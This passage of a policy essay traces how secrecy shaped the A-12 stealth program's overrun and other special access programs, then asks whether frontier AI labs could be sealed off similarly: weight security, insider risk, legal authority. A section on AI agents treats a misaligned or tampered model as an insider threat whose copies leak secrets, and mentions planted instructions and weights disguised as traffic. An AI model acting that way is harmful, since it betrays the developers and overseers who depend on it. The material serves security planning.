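| March 1990 | Gary Christle, a Pentagon cost analyst | At least $1 billion over |
| April 1990 | The two companies' executives | Within the ceiling |
| December 1990 | The Navy's A-12 office | About $2.7 billion over |

The Navy analyst gave her figures to the program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, who reported a lower estimate to his superiors. The comptroller's staff put their warning in a draft budget decision but withdrew it after the Secretary of the Navy and John Betti, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, disagreed.

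Christle's office routinely checked the cost reports on large contracts, but it had no access to the A-12. It gained access because Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had ordered a review of four major aircraft. According to *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026), a first-hand account by a colleague in the same office, one of Christle's analysts was given access on March 26, 1990, and immediately called the contract a disaster. Christle compared the figures with those of earlier aircraft at the same stage and had his estimate within about a day.

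Betti heard it on April 4. He later told investigators he considered Christle "very knowledgeable" but a "new kid on the block" on this program. He telephoned the companies' executives, who reassured him. However, the head of General Dynamics later said he had thought an overrun of $100 million to $300 million was possible. Cheney attended two briefings at which staff mentioned a possible overrun, but nobody stressed it. On April 26 he told Congress that the A-12 would go ahead and would fly early the next year.

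Eight days later the companies told Elberfeld that they would very probably exceed the ceiling. His superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, refused to tell the Navy's acquisition chief, reportedly saying, "I'm not going to take a problem to [Cann] without a solution." Elberfeld then said nothing about this at a meeting on buying the first six production aircraft. The Navy ordered them on May 31 for about $1.2 billion. On June 1, the companies announced that the A-12 would be late, would cost more than they could absorb and would not meet all its specifications.

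### How much of this was secrecy?

The Secretary of the Navy ordered an inquiry led by Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer, whose team interviewed witnesses under oath. Beach concluded in November 1990 that the existing cost controls could have revealed the size of the problem if managers had used them properly. The Navy censured and reassigned two senior officers and forced a third to retire. Betti resigned in December after the Department of Defense Inspector General faulted him for accepting general assurances over his own staff's analysis. Abba thought this unfair, and Beach's team had found that Betti acted appropriately. Christle belonged to that team, so it was not neutral about his warning, but the inspector general independently accepted the team's account of events.

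Elberfeld, Calvert and Betti all had access to the program, so secrecy can't explain why they failed to act. The fixed price, the immature technology and the tight schedule explain most of the overrun. The companies wanted full payments, and Navy officials wanted approval for the next stage.

Secrecy did weaken the outside checks. Without the special access rules, Christle's office would have seen the cost reports from the beginning and might well have found the overrun in 1989. When Christle did see them, Betti discounted his analysis partly because Christle was new to the program, since the access rules had kept him out. Officials also abandoned normal reporting procedures and passed on information by word of mouth, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

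In January 1990, Pentagon cost analysts visited General Dynamics in Fort Worth and had to leave their notes with the company for a security review. The company lost one set, then concluded that the notes had contained nothing classified. The inspector general questioned any procedure that let a contractor control its overseers' papers.

By late 1990 the companies were spending $120 million to $150 million a month. At that rate, canceling the A-12 six months earlier would have saved $720 million to $900 million. But giving Christle access sooner might not have led to an earlier cancellation, because officials had already shelved the comptroller's warning.

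Investors had trouble judging the program too. For the quarter ending in June 1990, General Dynamics reported a $450 million loss on the A-12, while McDonnell Douglas reported none, partly because it expected to win claims it had not yet submitted to the Navy. The inspector general rejected that assumption. Maroni had noted in 1989 that some companies working on SAPs had not filed all the financial reports that securities law required.

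### Twenty-three years in court

On January 5, 1991, Cheney met senior officials to decide whether to rescue the program. Whenever he asked how much more it would cost, they told him that nobody could be sure. Two days later, the Navy canceled the contract and declared the companies in default. Math and Hathaway (1991) of GAO told Congress in *Information on the A-12 Default Termination* that the Navy had paid the companies $2.69 billion. In return, it had accepted design and management reviews priced at $1.34 billion. It demanded the other $1.35 billion back but agreed to wait while the companies challenged the default decision. Math and Hathaway complained that the Pentagon had not given them enough access to its reasons for the delay.

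The companies sued. They argued, among other things, that the government knew from the F-117 and the B-2 how to build stealth aircraft and had wrongly withheld this "superior knowledge" from them. To test the claim, lawyers had to ask about some of the Air Force's most closely guarded secrets. The government gave ten members of the companies' legal team access to parts of both programs. According to the Supreme Court's 2011 opinion, a former Navy official then gave a deposition revealing secrets that neither side's lawyers had permission to know. Copies of the deposition circulated for about a month before security officials noticed. After a second such disclosure, the Air Force warned that even innocuous questions could expose secret programs, and the trial court stopped the companies from gathering evidence on the issue.

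The trial court awarded the companies $1.2 billion in 1996, but the appeals court overturned the decision. The government later won at trial, and in 2009 the Federal Circuit upheld the default. The companies still could not use their superior-knowledge defense. In 2011, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that when state secrets block a plausible defense of this kind, neither side can win. Under this result, which the justices called "rough, very rough, equity", each side keeps the money and property it already has.

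The two sides settled in January 2014. Each company agreed to provide about $200 million in goods and services, according to the Department of Justice's *Government and Contractors Seek to End Long-Running “A-12” Litigation*. Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, supplied three electronic-warfare aircraft as part of its share.

The trial court thought both sides could make a persuasive case about superior knowledge. If the companies were right, secrecy helped cause the technical failure as well as hide it. The courts never decided the question because they could not do so without exposing the secrets.

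### A missile, a bomber and a nuclear rocket

The Tri-Service Standoff Attack Missile (TSSAM) was a stealthy cruise missile that Northrop developed under special access rules. Its estimated unit price almost tripled, from $728,000 in 1986 to $2,062,000 in 1994, though these figures include inflation (Federation of American Scientists). GAO's *Missile Development* (1995) records that the Defense Secretary announced the cancellation of the $13.7 billion program in December 1994, after a series of failed flight tests. The government had spent about $3 billion over nine years, and Northrop Grumman sued for another $750 million (FlightGlobal).

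Congress knew about the TSSAM missile's problems. GAO (1993) noted that congressional committees had "continually expressed concerns" about it. The case is therefore better evidence that people with access can fail to stop a bad program than that secrecy kept them ignorant.

Secrecy about the B-2 bomber mainly limited public debate. The Pentagon admitted in 1981 that it was building a stealth bomber, but for years it told the public little about its cost. In 1986 it announced that 132 aircraft would cost $36.6 billion in 1981 dollars, which left out later inflation and so made the program look cheaper. The Air Force released a fuller estimate in December 1988. By the summer of 1989, the estimate was about $70 billion, and the government had already spent more than $20 billion.

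The United States bought 21 B-2 bombers for roughly $45 billion, or $2.1 billion each. Much of the increase in cost per aircraft came from buying fewer of them. Development cost about $25 billion, which is $0.2 billion per aircraft for the 132 planned but $1.2 billion for the 21 bought. Secrecy didn't cause this increase, but it delayed public debate until canceling the bomber would have meant writing off a huge investment.

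Timber Wind was a nuclear-powered rocket meant to intercept ballistic missiles. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which ran the missile-defense program that critics called "Star Wars", began the work in 1987 and spent about $139 million on it over the next few years, but the rocket never flew. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit Report on the Timber Wind Special Access Program* (1992) found that its special access status was not justified. This case supports the complaint about unnecessary special access programs more directly than the A-12 does, because the A-12 was a stealth aircraft and had secrets worth protecting.

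### Unspent billions and a front company

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and runs American spy satellites, kept its existence secret until 1992. Its work mostly falls under intelligence compartments, which are separate from special access programs, but its finances raise the same question about oversight. In August 1994, leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee revealed that the NRO was building a headquarters in the Virginia suburbs for more than $300 million, and said it had not properly told them the full cost. Officials replied that the money had been in the NRO's budget requests. A joint review by the CIA and the Pentagon found no intent to mislead Congress but criticized how the office had presented the project.

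A larger problem emerged the next year. The NRO had accumulated unspent money from its satellite programs, and estimates of the total rose from more than $1 billion to almost $4 billion as auditors went through the accounts. Congress had approved new funds without knowing how much the office already had, although the money was not stolen or lost. The director of central intelligence, John Deutch, had not known either, and in February 1996 he removed the two officials who ran the office.

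Yellow Fruit, an Army unit set up in the early 1980s to protect secret operations, is the clearest example of dishonesty. It worked behind a front company in Virginia, and its officers handled cash under rules that made normal accounting difficult. In 1983 a member of the unit reported suspicious expenses, and the Army investigated and shut the unit down. A court-martial convicted its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Dale Duncan, in 1986 and sentenced him to ten years in prison. The insider's role in exposing the fraud supports the view that secret units need a safe way for their own staff to report misconduct.

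### The Area 51 workers

Former workers at the secret air base beside Groom Lake sued the government in 1994, along with the widows of Robert Frost, a sheet-metal worker, and one other worker. They said that contractors had burned hazardous waste in open trenches at the base and that the smoke had made workers ill. The plaintiffs wanted the government to obey the waste laws and to reveal what had been in the smoke, partly so that doctors could treat the survivors. They sued under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, which let citizens enforce environmental rules but did not offer them damages.

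The Air Force invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows the government to withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security. It argued that a list of chemicals or a soil sample could reveal what materials it used at the base. The argument had some basis, because the coatings on stealth aircraft were among its most important secrets. It also meant that evidence that could prove a health hazard could also reveal secrets about a weapon.

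The Environmental Protection Agency inspected the base after the lawsuit began. In September 1995, President Clinton exempted the site from any requirement under environmental law to disclose classified information about it. The trial judge dismissed the case because it could not proceed without the secrets, and an appeals court agreed in 1998. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The courts never decided whether the burning had happened as the workers described or whether it had made anyone ill. Civilian inspectors entered the base, so it had some environmental oversight, but the workers could not see the results of the inspections.

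### Who in Congress can look?

In 1994 Representative Patricia Schroeder, who chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee on research and technology, complained about the number of SAPs and added, "I'm not cleared for all of them!" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *Protecting Government Against the Public*, 1994). The newsletter suggested that she vote against funding anything she was not allowed to know about.

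Recent arguments over access have mostly concerned unidentified anomalous phenomena, the government's current name for UFOs. In July 2023 David Grusch, a former intelligence officer, told a House Oversight subcommittee that the government had hidden a program to recover crashed craft of nonhuman origin and that officials had refused him access to it. Several members complained that the Pentagon was keeping information from them too. Pentagon rules generally require members outside the defense and intelligence committees to get special approval to see a SAP, so the Pentagon would refuse some requests even if the program Grusch described did not exist.

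In December 2023, Congress restricted funding for any secret work on unidentified anomalous phenomena that officials had not reported to it. In March 2024, the Pentagon office that investigates reports of these phenomena said it had found no evidence of recovered extraterrestrial technology. It concluded that witnesses had mistaken real secret programs for alien-related ones, and that officials had properly reported those programs to Congress. At a House hearing in November 2024, members received a document describing an alleged unacknowledged special access program called Immaculate Constellation. The Pentagon said it had no record of the program.

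The evidence for the crashed craft is very weak. But a Pentagon denial could not satisfy members of Congress who suspected the Pentagon of hiding a program, and the members who could check were not free to publish what they saw. Giving a few trusted skeptics wider access might resolve more of these disputes than another public hearing.

### Do secret programs overrun more often?

Open programs can go wrong in much the same way as the A-12. The C-17 transport, an open program covered by the same 1990 review, also came from McDonnell Douglas and had a fixed-price development contract. Its costs exceeded the contract's ceiling by more than $1 billion. In 1993 the Defense Secretary dismissed the general who had managed it and disciplined three other officials, after the inspector general found that they had improperly helped the company with payments. The review had missed the C-17's trouble.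 In April 1990, Betti told Cheney that the A-12 was the only one of the four aircraft with a cost risk.

The F-117 is the best counterexample. It also ran over budget, but it entered service quickly and performed well in the 1991 war against Iraq. The F-117 and A-12 were both stealth aircraft under special access rules, so secrecy alone cannot explain their different results.

In a 1992 review, the closest thing to a systematic comparison, GAO found that cost increases, delays and performance problems were similar in special access and other programs. This counts against the idea that secrecy usually makes programs fail, but the public summary gives no numbers.

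A small study could easily miss a real difference. Suppose cost growth typically varies by 40 percentage points from one program to another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of *d* points, a study would need roughly this many programs of each kind:

*n* = 16 × (40 ÷ *d*)²

GAO's 1989 audit examined about 30 secret acquisition programs. A comparison of 30 secret programs with 30 open ones could reliably detect only very large differences, of about 29 points or more. Detecting a 20-point difference would take 64 of each.

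A better study would match secret and open programs by type, date, technical difficulty and contract, then compare how much their costs grew. It would also measure how long each internal warning took to reach someone with the power to stop the program. For the A-12, at least eight months passed between the Navy analyst's warning in July 1989 and Christle's briefing of Betti. Nobody has published such a study. Researchers would need access to canceled programs that are still secret, because leaving them out would make secret programs look more successful than they were.

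## Could frontier AI development be sealed off like a stealth program?

In the United States, private companies do most of the work of building frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, in ordinary offices and commercial data centers. Some people want the government to take over this work or surround it with the kind of secrecy that once protected the F-117. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026).

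The F-117's secrecy protected one type of aircraft and the knowledge of how to build it. An AI company has unpublished methods, trained models, huge data centers, staff who change employers, and products that anyone can use. Special access controls suit some of these much better than others.

### Model weights

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, stored in a file that can be several terabytes in size. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on suitable chips. Building a stealth fighter from stolen drawings would take years, but a thief who has the weights already has the finished product. The weights don't include the methods for building the next model, though.

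Model weights are well suited to a compartment. A company can limit the number of copies, record every access, let only a few people read the file, and restrict how fast data leaves the building. For example, a thief could copy two terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. Capping the connection at one megabit per second would increase that to about 185 days, giving security staff much longer to notice.

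Such a cap is practical only while few people use the model. If a billion people each received 1,000 words a day from it, the answers would total about six terabytes a day, three times the size of the weights. A thief who could disguise the weights as answers could hide them in that traffic.

Selling a model also lets outsiders learn its secrets without breaking in. More than a billion people use AI, whereas the F-117 had one customer, which kept it in a hangar during the day. In distillation, a rival trains its own model to imitate the answers of a better one. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with one of OpenAI's models, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Researchers have also recovered parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries. Sella Nevo, a security researcher at RAND, told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable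 way to put a model on the internet and be sure that outsiders can't extract its secrets.

OpenAI's weights have already entered a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3 model for work on subjects such as the aging of plutonium. OpenAI also states that it deployed its models there. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), as quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, describes an OpenAI representative arriving in May 2025 with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases. The laboratory's announcement confirms the installation but doesn't describe how the weights arrived.

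The public could already use o3, so the classified installation protected the laboratory's questions more than it protected the model. It also involved only a finished model, which researchers had built at a commercial company.

### RAND's five security levels

Nevo led a RAND study that defined five levels of security for model weights, each meant to stop a more capable attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
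|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists, and untargeted attacks by others |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organized cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies |

An SL5 defense has to withstand agencies with a thousand or more staff, who may work on one target for years. According to AI Frontiers, such an agency could attack the network, recruit employees and tamper with chips before delivery, all at once. It could also look for clues to a model's design in the building's power use and stray electronic signals.

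The weights would therefore need something like a SAP facility, with thick walls, armed guards and servers disconnected from outside networks. The project would have to check its hardware for hidden back doors. It could also require two people to approve high-risk tasks, as the National Security Agency began doing after Edward Snowden's leaks.

Nevo considers SL5 necessary only when it is critical to stop a state's top-priority operations. Even then, he said, the strictest rules would apply to small groups working directly on the frontier models, because most work in a lab doesn't require reading the full weights.

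The levels are still closer to goals than to a checklist. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which Nevo co-wrote, calls for standards that spell out the controls, access rules and monitoring each level requires, and for parallel standards for research methods. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI labs, and they disclose that the company could profit from their recommendations.

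### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make AI models cheaper to train or more capable. The strongest account of how easily these secrets could leak is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which reports on an investigation by the company Gladstone AI. Current and former researchers at frontier labs told Harris and Harris that some individual insights could each let a rival train a model ten times more efficiently. In the report's hypothetical example, this cuts the cost of training a model from $10 billion to $1 billion. One expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes.

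Searching researchers' bags would not stop them from leaving with ideas they remember. Stolen ideas may also be easier to use in AI than they were in stealth. An engineer with a piece of the F-117's skin still needed factories and years of practice, while a team that hears about a training method can often try it on a small model first.

An obvious objection to sealing the labs is that their ideas would spread anyway. People who move to another firm take what they know with them, and a rival may find the same method independently. DeepSeek used three fairly simple techniques that, according to Harris and Harris, together made its training more than ten times as efficient, and then it published them. That supports their claim that such methods are valuable, but it also means that a Chinese company found large gains on its own, which compartmenting labs in California could not have prevented.

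But a later leak still does less harm. If a method will be out of date in a year, keeping it from a rival for six months protects half its useful life.

Someone can also record a confidential conversation without taking part in it. On October 9, 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of the Justice Department's announcement, says staff found the device around September 30, plugged into the back of a television and concealed in toilet paper. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Prosecutors say cameras recorded the engineer near the room, which he was not authorized to enter. They also allege that he used a productivity tool to look up the company's meeting rooms and calendars.

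Officials described an effort to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The charge against the employee is still only an allegation, and the defense has asked the public to withhold judgment, according to Bot Mutiny.

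SAP facilities ban recording devices, with searches at the door, to stop this kind of eavesdropping. OpenAI evidently had some effective security too, since its staff found the recorder within days.

### Buildings and people

Nobody can hide a large data center for long. It needs land, cooling and a connection to the power grid, and an outsider who learns its power supply can estimate how much computing it does. Harris and Harris put the consumption of an H100, an AI chip that was common in 2025, at about 1,340 watts, and the data center uses another 10 to 30 percent for cooling and other overheads. A one-gigawatt site could therefore run

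1,000,000,000 ÷ (1,340 × 1.3) ≈ 570,000 chips

or about 680,000 at the lower overhead. The estimate is rougher if the outsider doesn't know which chips are inside. Still, the position resembles that of the Soviet plutonium plants, which the CIA could photograph from above without learning what the designers were working on. A data center could be an acknowledged program with secret contents, but a cover story would be a waste of money.

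The companies' offices and leaders are just as visible. 2 News (2026) reported that police arrested a man outside OpenAI's headquarters in April 2026, and that prosecutors accused him of throwing an incendiary device at the gate of chief executive Sam Altman's home.

A lab's staff are the hardest part to fit into a special access program, because these programs normally admit only U.S. citizens. AI Frontiers reports that, by one measure, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China. A senior researcher at an American lab told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of its researchers were born abroad. Many people born abroad are U.S. citizens, so the rule would exclude fewer researchers than these figures suggest. It would still exclude some of the best, who could then join a competitor.

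Harris and Harris recommend expanding a program that helps national laboratories hire foreign specialists. They also want tougher vetting, because former intelligence officers told them that the Chinese government pressures researchers, including some U.S. citizens, through relatives and property in China. The vetting would cover family locations and travel, and staff would hand over personal phones and laptops for review. Harris and Harris accept that this would slow the work and frustrate researchers.

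The Soviet Union could keep bomb designers in a closed city because they had nowhere else to go, but AI engineers have other job offers. The policy researcher Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that the best AI engineers would join a startup rather than move to a remote site in North Dakota.

### How bad is security now?

Harris and Harris spent a year investigating and interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and data-center builders. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. One former OpenAI researcher described two security holes that together would have let someone steal the company's most valuable model weights undetected. He said managers knew about the holes and left them open for months. Another researcher said people at his lab joked that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab".

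Most of these witnesses are anonymous, and parts of the published report are blacked out, so outsiders can't check who was in a position to know or how many of the stories describe the same events. The account of the two holes is specific and comes from someone who had worked at the company, but the conclusion that every lab is penetrated rests largely on the judgment of former officials. They may well be right, but the report doesn't document the theft of any particular model.

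The report calls for building a new, secure, gigawatt-scale data center, possibly starting within months. It also recommends that the government regularly share intelligence with the labs about the threats they face and help pay for tools that make secure work less cumbersome. Sharing intelligence seems worth doing whatever happens to the other proposals, because it costs little and doesn't interrupt research.

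CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that placing frontier AI work beside existing nuclear laboratories would create gray zones around the classified networks. A hacker who broke in to steal commercial AI secrets could also obtain information related to nuclear weapons.

### Designs for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how the government could reduce the dangers if it put all AGI development into one project, but takes no position on whether it should. A board of technical experts would approve or reject the training of new models, and both staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on a predefined list.

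For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a government message system set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She would also give staff a channel for dissent that must resolve complaints as well as record them. The Navy's A-12 shows why resolving them matters, since its managers had the cost warnings for months and a faster message system would not have made them act.

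Other proposals would leave the companies in charge and regulate their security. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven sets of American security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They expect mandatory government standards with inspections to give the most protection and impose the heaviest burden. Security conditions for selling AI to federal agencies would be lighter but cover only companies that wanted the business. An industry certificate would be easier to accept and probably less strict. Voluntary cooperation would be the least burdensome and least protective approach. These rankings are the researchers' judgments, since no country has tried all four approaches on AI labs.

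### Is the Manhattan Project a good model?

Gibbons thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is misdirecting AI policy. She accepts that it conveys the danger of giving a few people enormous responsibility. But a nuclear weapon harms people when a leader launches it, whereas an AI model may do harm after its release, through the people who use it. She quotes two experts who wrote that the nuclear world "holds no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability. The Manhattan Project's methods were designed for a weapon that stayed in military hands.

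Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, object to a national project for a different reason. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction unless the world halts its development. They think a race for military advantage would leave too little time to notice that a system was dangerous, and could provoke China to join the race or sabotage the project. They do see one advantage in centralization, because a government could stop one project more easily than several.

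In a situation called "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold back because rivals might wreck their AI projects. For that to stay stable, security must be good enough to keep AI from terrorists but weak enough for governments to see one another's progress. Rivals of a perfectly sealed project would have to guess at its progress, and they might assume the worst. U-2 spy planes and Corona satellites reduced such guessing about Soviet bombers and missiles.

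### AI agents inside the compartment

The designers of the Manhattan Project and the F-117 only had to decide which people could know a secret. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, now write most of the leading labs' code. As early as February 2025, insiders told Harris and Harris that AI had written as much as half of their lab's code. An agent that works on secret code has to read it, so agents need access rules too.

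Officials wrote the rules for special access programs with people in mind. Security officers ask about passports, relatives and foreign travel, none of which an AI agent has. A company can delete an agent's working memory after each task, which it can't do with an engineer's. This protects the secret only if the company also deletes or locks away the transcripts and doesn't train its next model on them. Otherwise the secret may end up in weights that the company later offers to the public.

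Agents also make compartments less effective at limiting leaks. In the invented drone project, the chance of losing all six compartments' secrets was about 1 in 74 million, but that assumed that people betray secrets independently. Suppose copies of one AI model work in every compartment, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has a hidden flaw that makes every copy leak. The chance of losing all six secrets is then 1 in 1,000, about 74,000 times as high. Using different models in different compartments would reduce this risk, but the company would have to use some weaker models.

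The flaw could come from an attacker who tampered with the model, or from training that gave it aims its developers didn't want. Barnett and Scher treat such a misaligned system as a kind of insider threat. An outsider can also plant instructions in a document that an agent reads.

Secrets could also leak through everyday use of AI agents. An engineer who isn't read into a compartment might ask a company-wide agent why a training run used so little memory, and an agent with access to the secret method may explain it. For each task, the agent should therefore have no wider access than the person who assigned the task.

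Strict limits make agents less effective, because an agent that can see only part of the code will miss the cause of a fault when it lies elsewhere, or rewrite something that already exists. At Los Alamos, Feynman's punched-card team worked much faster once he was allowed to tell them what their calculations were for. A lab that cut its agents off from the rest of the project would risk slowing down most of its programming. One compromise is to let agents read widely inside a sealed network while tightly restricting what they can send out of it.

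Few people have worked out such rules in detail. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research to rank security priorities. The experts rated a national policy to deter theft most important, followed by better sharing of information about incidents and then permission systems for AI agents. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that her project's board set limits on what AI systems may do in research.

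### Three ways to seal a lab

The government and the labs could combine these controls in several ways. The table compares three.

| Design | Gain | Delay | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full special access for all frontier work | Protects weights, methods and plans | Severe: clearances for thousands, and the loss of many foreign staff | People who already know the methods, and rivals who rediscover them |
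| Compartments for weights and key methods only | Protects the most valuable secrets | Moderate: affects a few hundred people and their tools | Methods that spread to other teams, and models on public sale |
| Cleared staff inside commercial firms | Lets firms receive classified warnings and advise the government | Slight | Uncleared colleagues keep their access |

The third design already exists on a small scale. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI said that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety at the laboratories. But a clearance does nothing to protect the company's own secrets unless the company also restricts what everyone else can access.

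Much of the benefit of full special access comes from the small compartment at its center. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and, again, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. The chance that the company employs at least one spy is 99 percent. If only 100 people can reach the weights, the chance that at least one of them is a spy is about 10 percent. Vetting the other 4,900 employees for months might catch some spies, but it would do little to lower that 10 percent.

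Whether to apply special access controls to methods depends on how much a rival relies on theft. As a hypothetical example, suppose full special access slows a lab by 20 percent and delays the leak of its methods from three months to nine. A rival that only copies would go from three months behind to about seven, measured by the lab's old pace, while a rival that does its own research would gain 2.4 months on the lab every year. The same controls could therefore help against one competitor and hurt against another. DeepSeek's published techniques suggest that the leading Chinese companies do at least some of their own research.

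This evidence favors compartments for the weights and a few key methods over the other two options. Full special access would make more sense for a government project that sold nothing to the public, but only if the government could find enough researchers willing and eligible to join. Who could lawfully impose either design and who would inspect it are separate questions.

A company could also vary the controls over time. Nobody outside the company needs the model between the end of training and the public release, so the company can keep it off the internet and limit access to a small group during that period. Stealth aircraft were similarly easiest to protect before they were used in combat, while they flew over a closed range in Nevada.

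## Who could lawfully classify AI work, and who would check it?

A president could not turn an AI company's research into a special access program (SAP) by signing an order. SAPs protect classified information, and Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. A training method that a company's staff invent with company money normally meets none of those conditions. To restrict it, the government would need the company's consent, an existing law that applies, or a new law.

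| Legal power | Could it restrict a company's AI methods today? |
|---|---|
| Classification by contract | Yes, if the company agrees |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Only if the company applies for a patent |
| Atomic Energy Act | Only if the information concerns nuclear weapons, materials or energy |
| Export controls | Partly, by keeping technology from foreign nationals |
| A law classifying AI research | No, because Congress has not passed one |

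A company that accepts a classified contract also accepts its security rules, and courts enforce the secrecy agreements that its staff sign. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book without the agency's review, and in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his profits from it. The government did not argue in that case that the book contained secrets. But a contract covers only the work done under it. If a lab trained a model on its own and later adapted it for the Pentagon, the original methods would normally stay outside the classification system.

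The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep an invention secret without the inventor's consent. Defense agencies can inspect patent applications, and if one of them decides that publication would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year and can be renewed. An AI company can avoid this process by not applying for a patent, and companies already choose not to patent their algorithmic secrets.

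*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) calls the Atomic Energy Act the best precedent for classifying AI research. Under the Act, nuclear information is secret from the moment someone produces it ("born secret"), whether in a government laboratory, a company or a university. Read literally, the Act would make a workable bomb design secret even if a commercial chatbot had written it. It would not cover the method used to train the chatbot.

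Mark and Scher conclude that no agency now has the authority to classify AI research in general. Courts expect Congress to clearly authorize such an important power before an agency claims it. The government might try the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry to meet defense needs. But Congress wrote that law to increase supplies, and Mark and Scher think a court could easily reject its use for secrecy.

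### The June 2026 export ban

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched the models off for every customer.

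Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. The law firm knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls this way. The Commerce Department lifted the ban on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

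For 18 days, the government imposed something like the citizenship rule for SAPs on a private company, without requiring clearances or secrecy agreements. But export controls do not keep information secret among Americans, and Mark and Scher note that these controls do not cover academic researchers as broadly as the Atomic Energy Act does.

### Would a secrecy law survive in court?

A law that classified AI research would run into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially hostile to "prior restraints", which block publication in advance. In 1971 the government asked the Supreme Court to keep the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Mark and Scher take their test from that case: the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

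In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, finding it dangerous enough to justify the ban. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether Congress can make privately developed ideas secret from the moment they are created.

Model weights would probably get less free-speech protection than methods. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a license to publish his encryption program. Federal courts in California treated source code, which programmers read, as a form of expression, but an appeals court did not extend this to object code, which only computers read. The rulings don't bind other courts. Mark and Scher expect judges to reason similarly about AI, protecting training algorithms because engineers write and discuss them, but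 not weights, which nobody reads. If so, the government would have less legal power to restrict methods than weights, even though methods are harder to keep from leaking.

The government could defend a licensing system for releasing models more easily than a ban on publishing research. Licensing would need clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. The government could also cite harms that have not happened yet to justify restrictions. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even training in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

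Normal rulemaking would also be slow. Two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and a 60-day public comment period could take 240 days, on top of the time needed to write the rules. Mark and Scher want Congress to waive much of this process for AI. That would help the rules keep up with the technology, but it would give outsiders fewer chances to object to a secrecy system before it started.

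### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the export ban, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register as Executive Order 14409. It gave officials 60 days to set up a system with four steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and choose a threshold.
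2. A developer asks whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications, decides after consulting other officials. A model that qualifies is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

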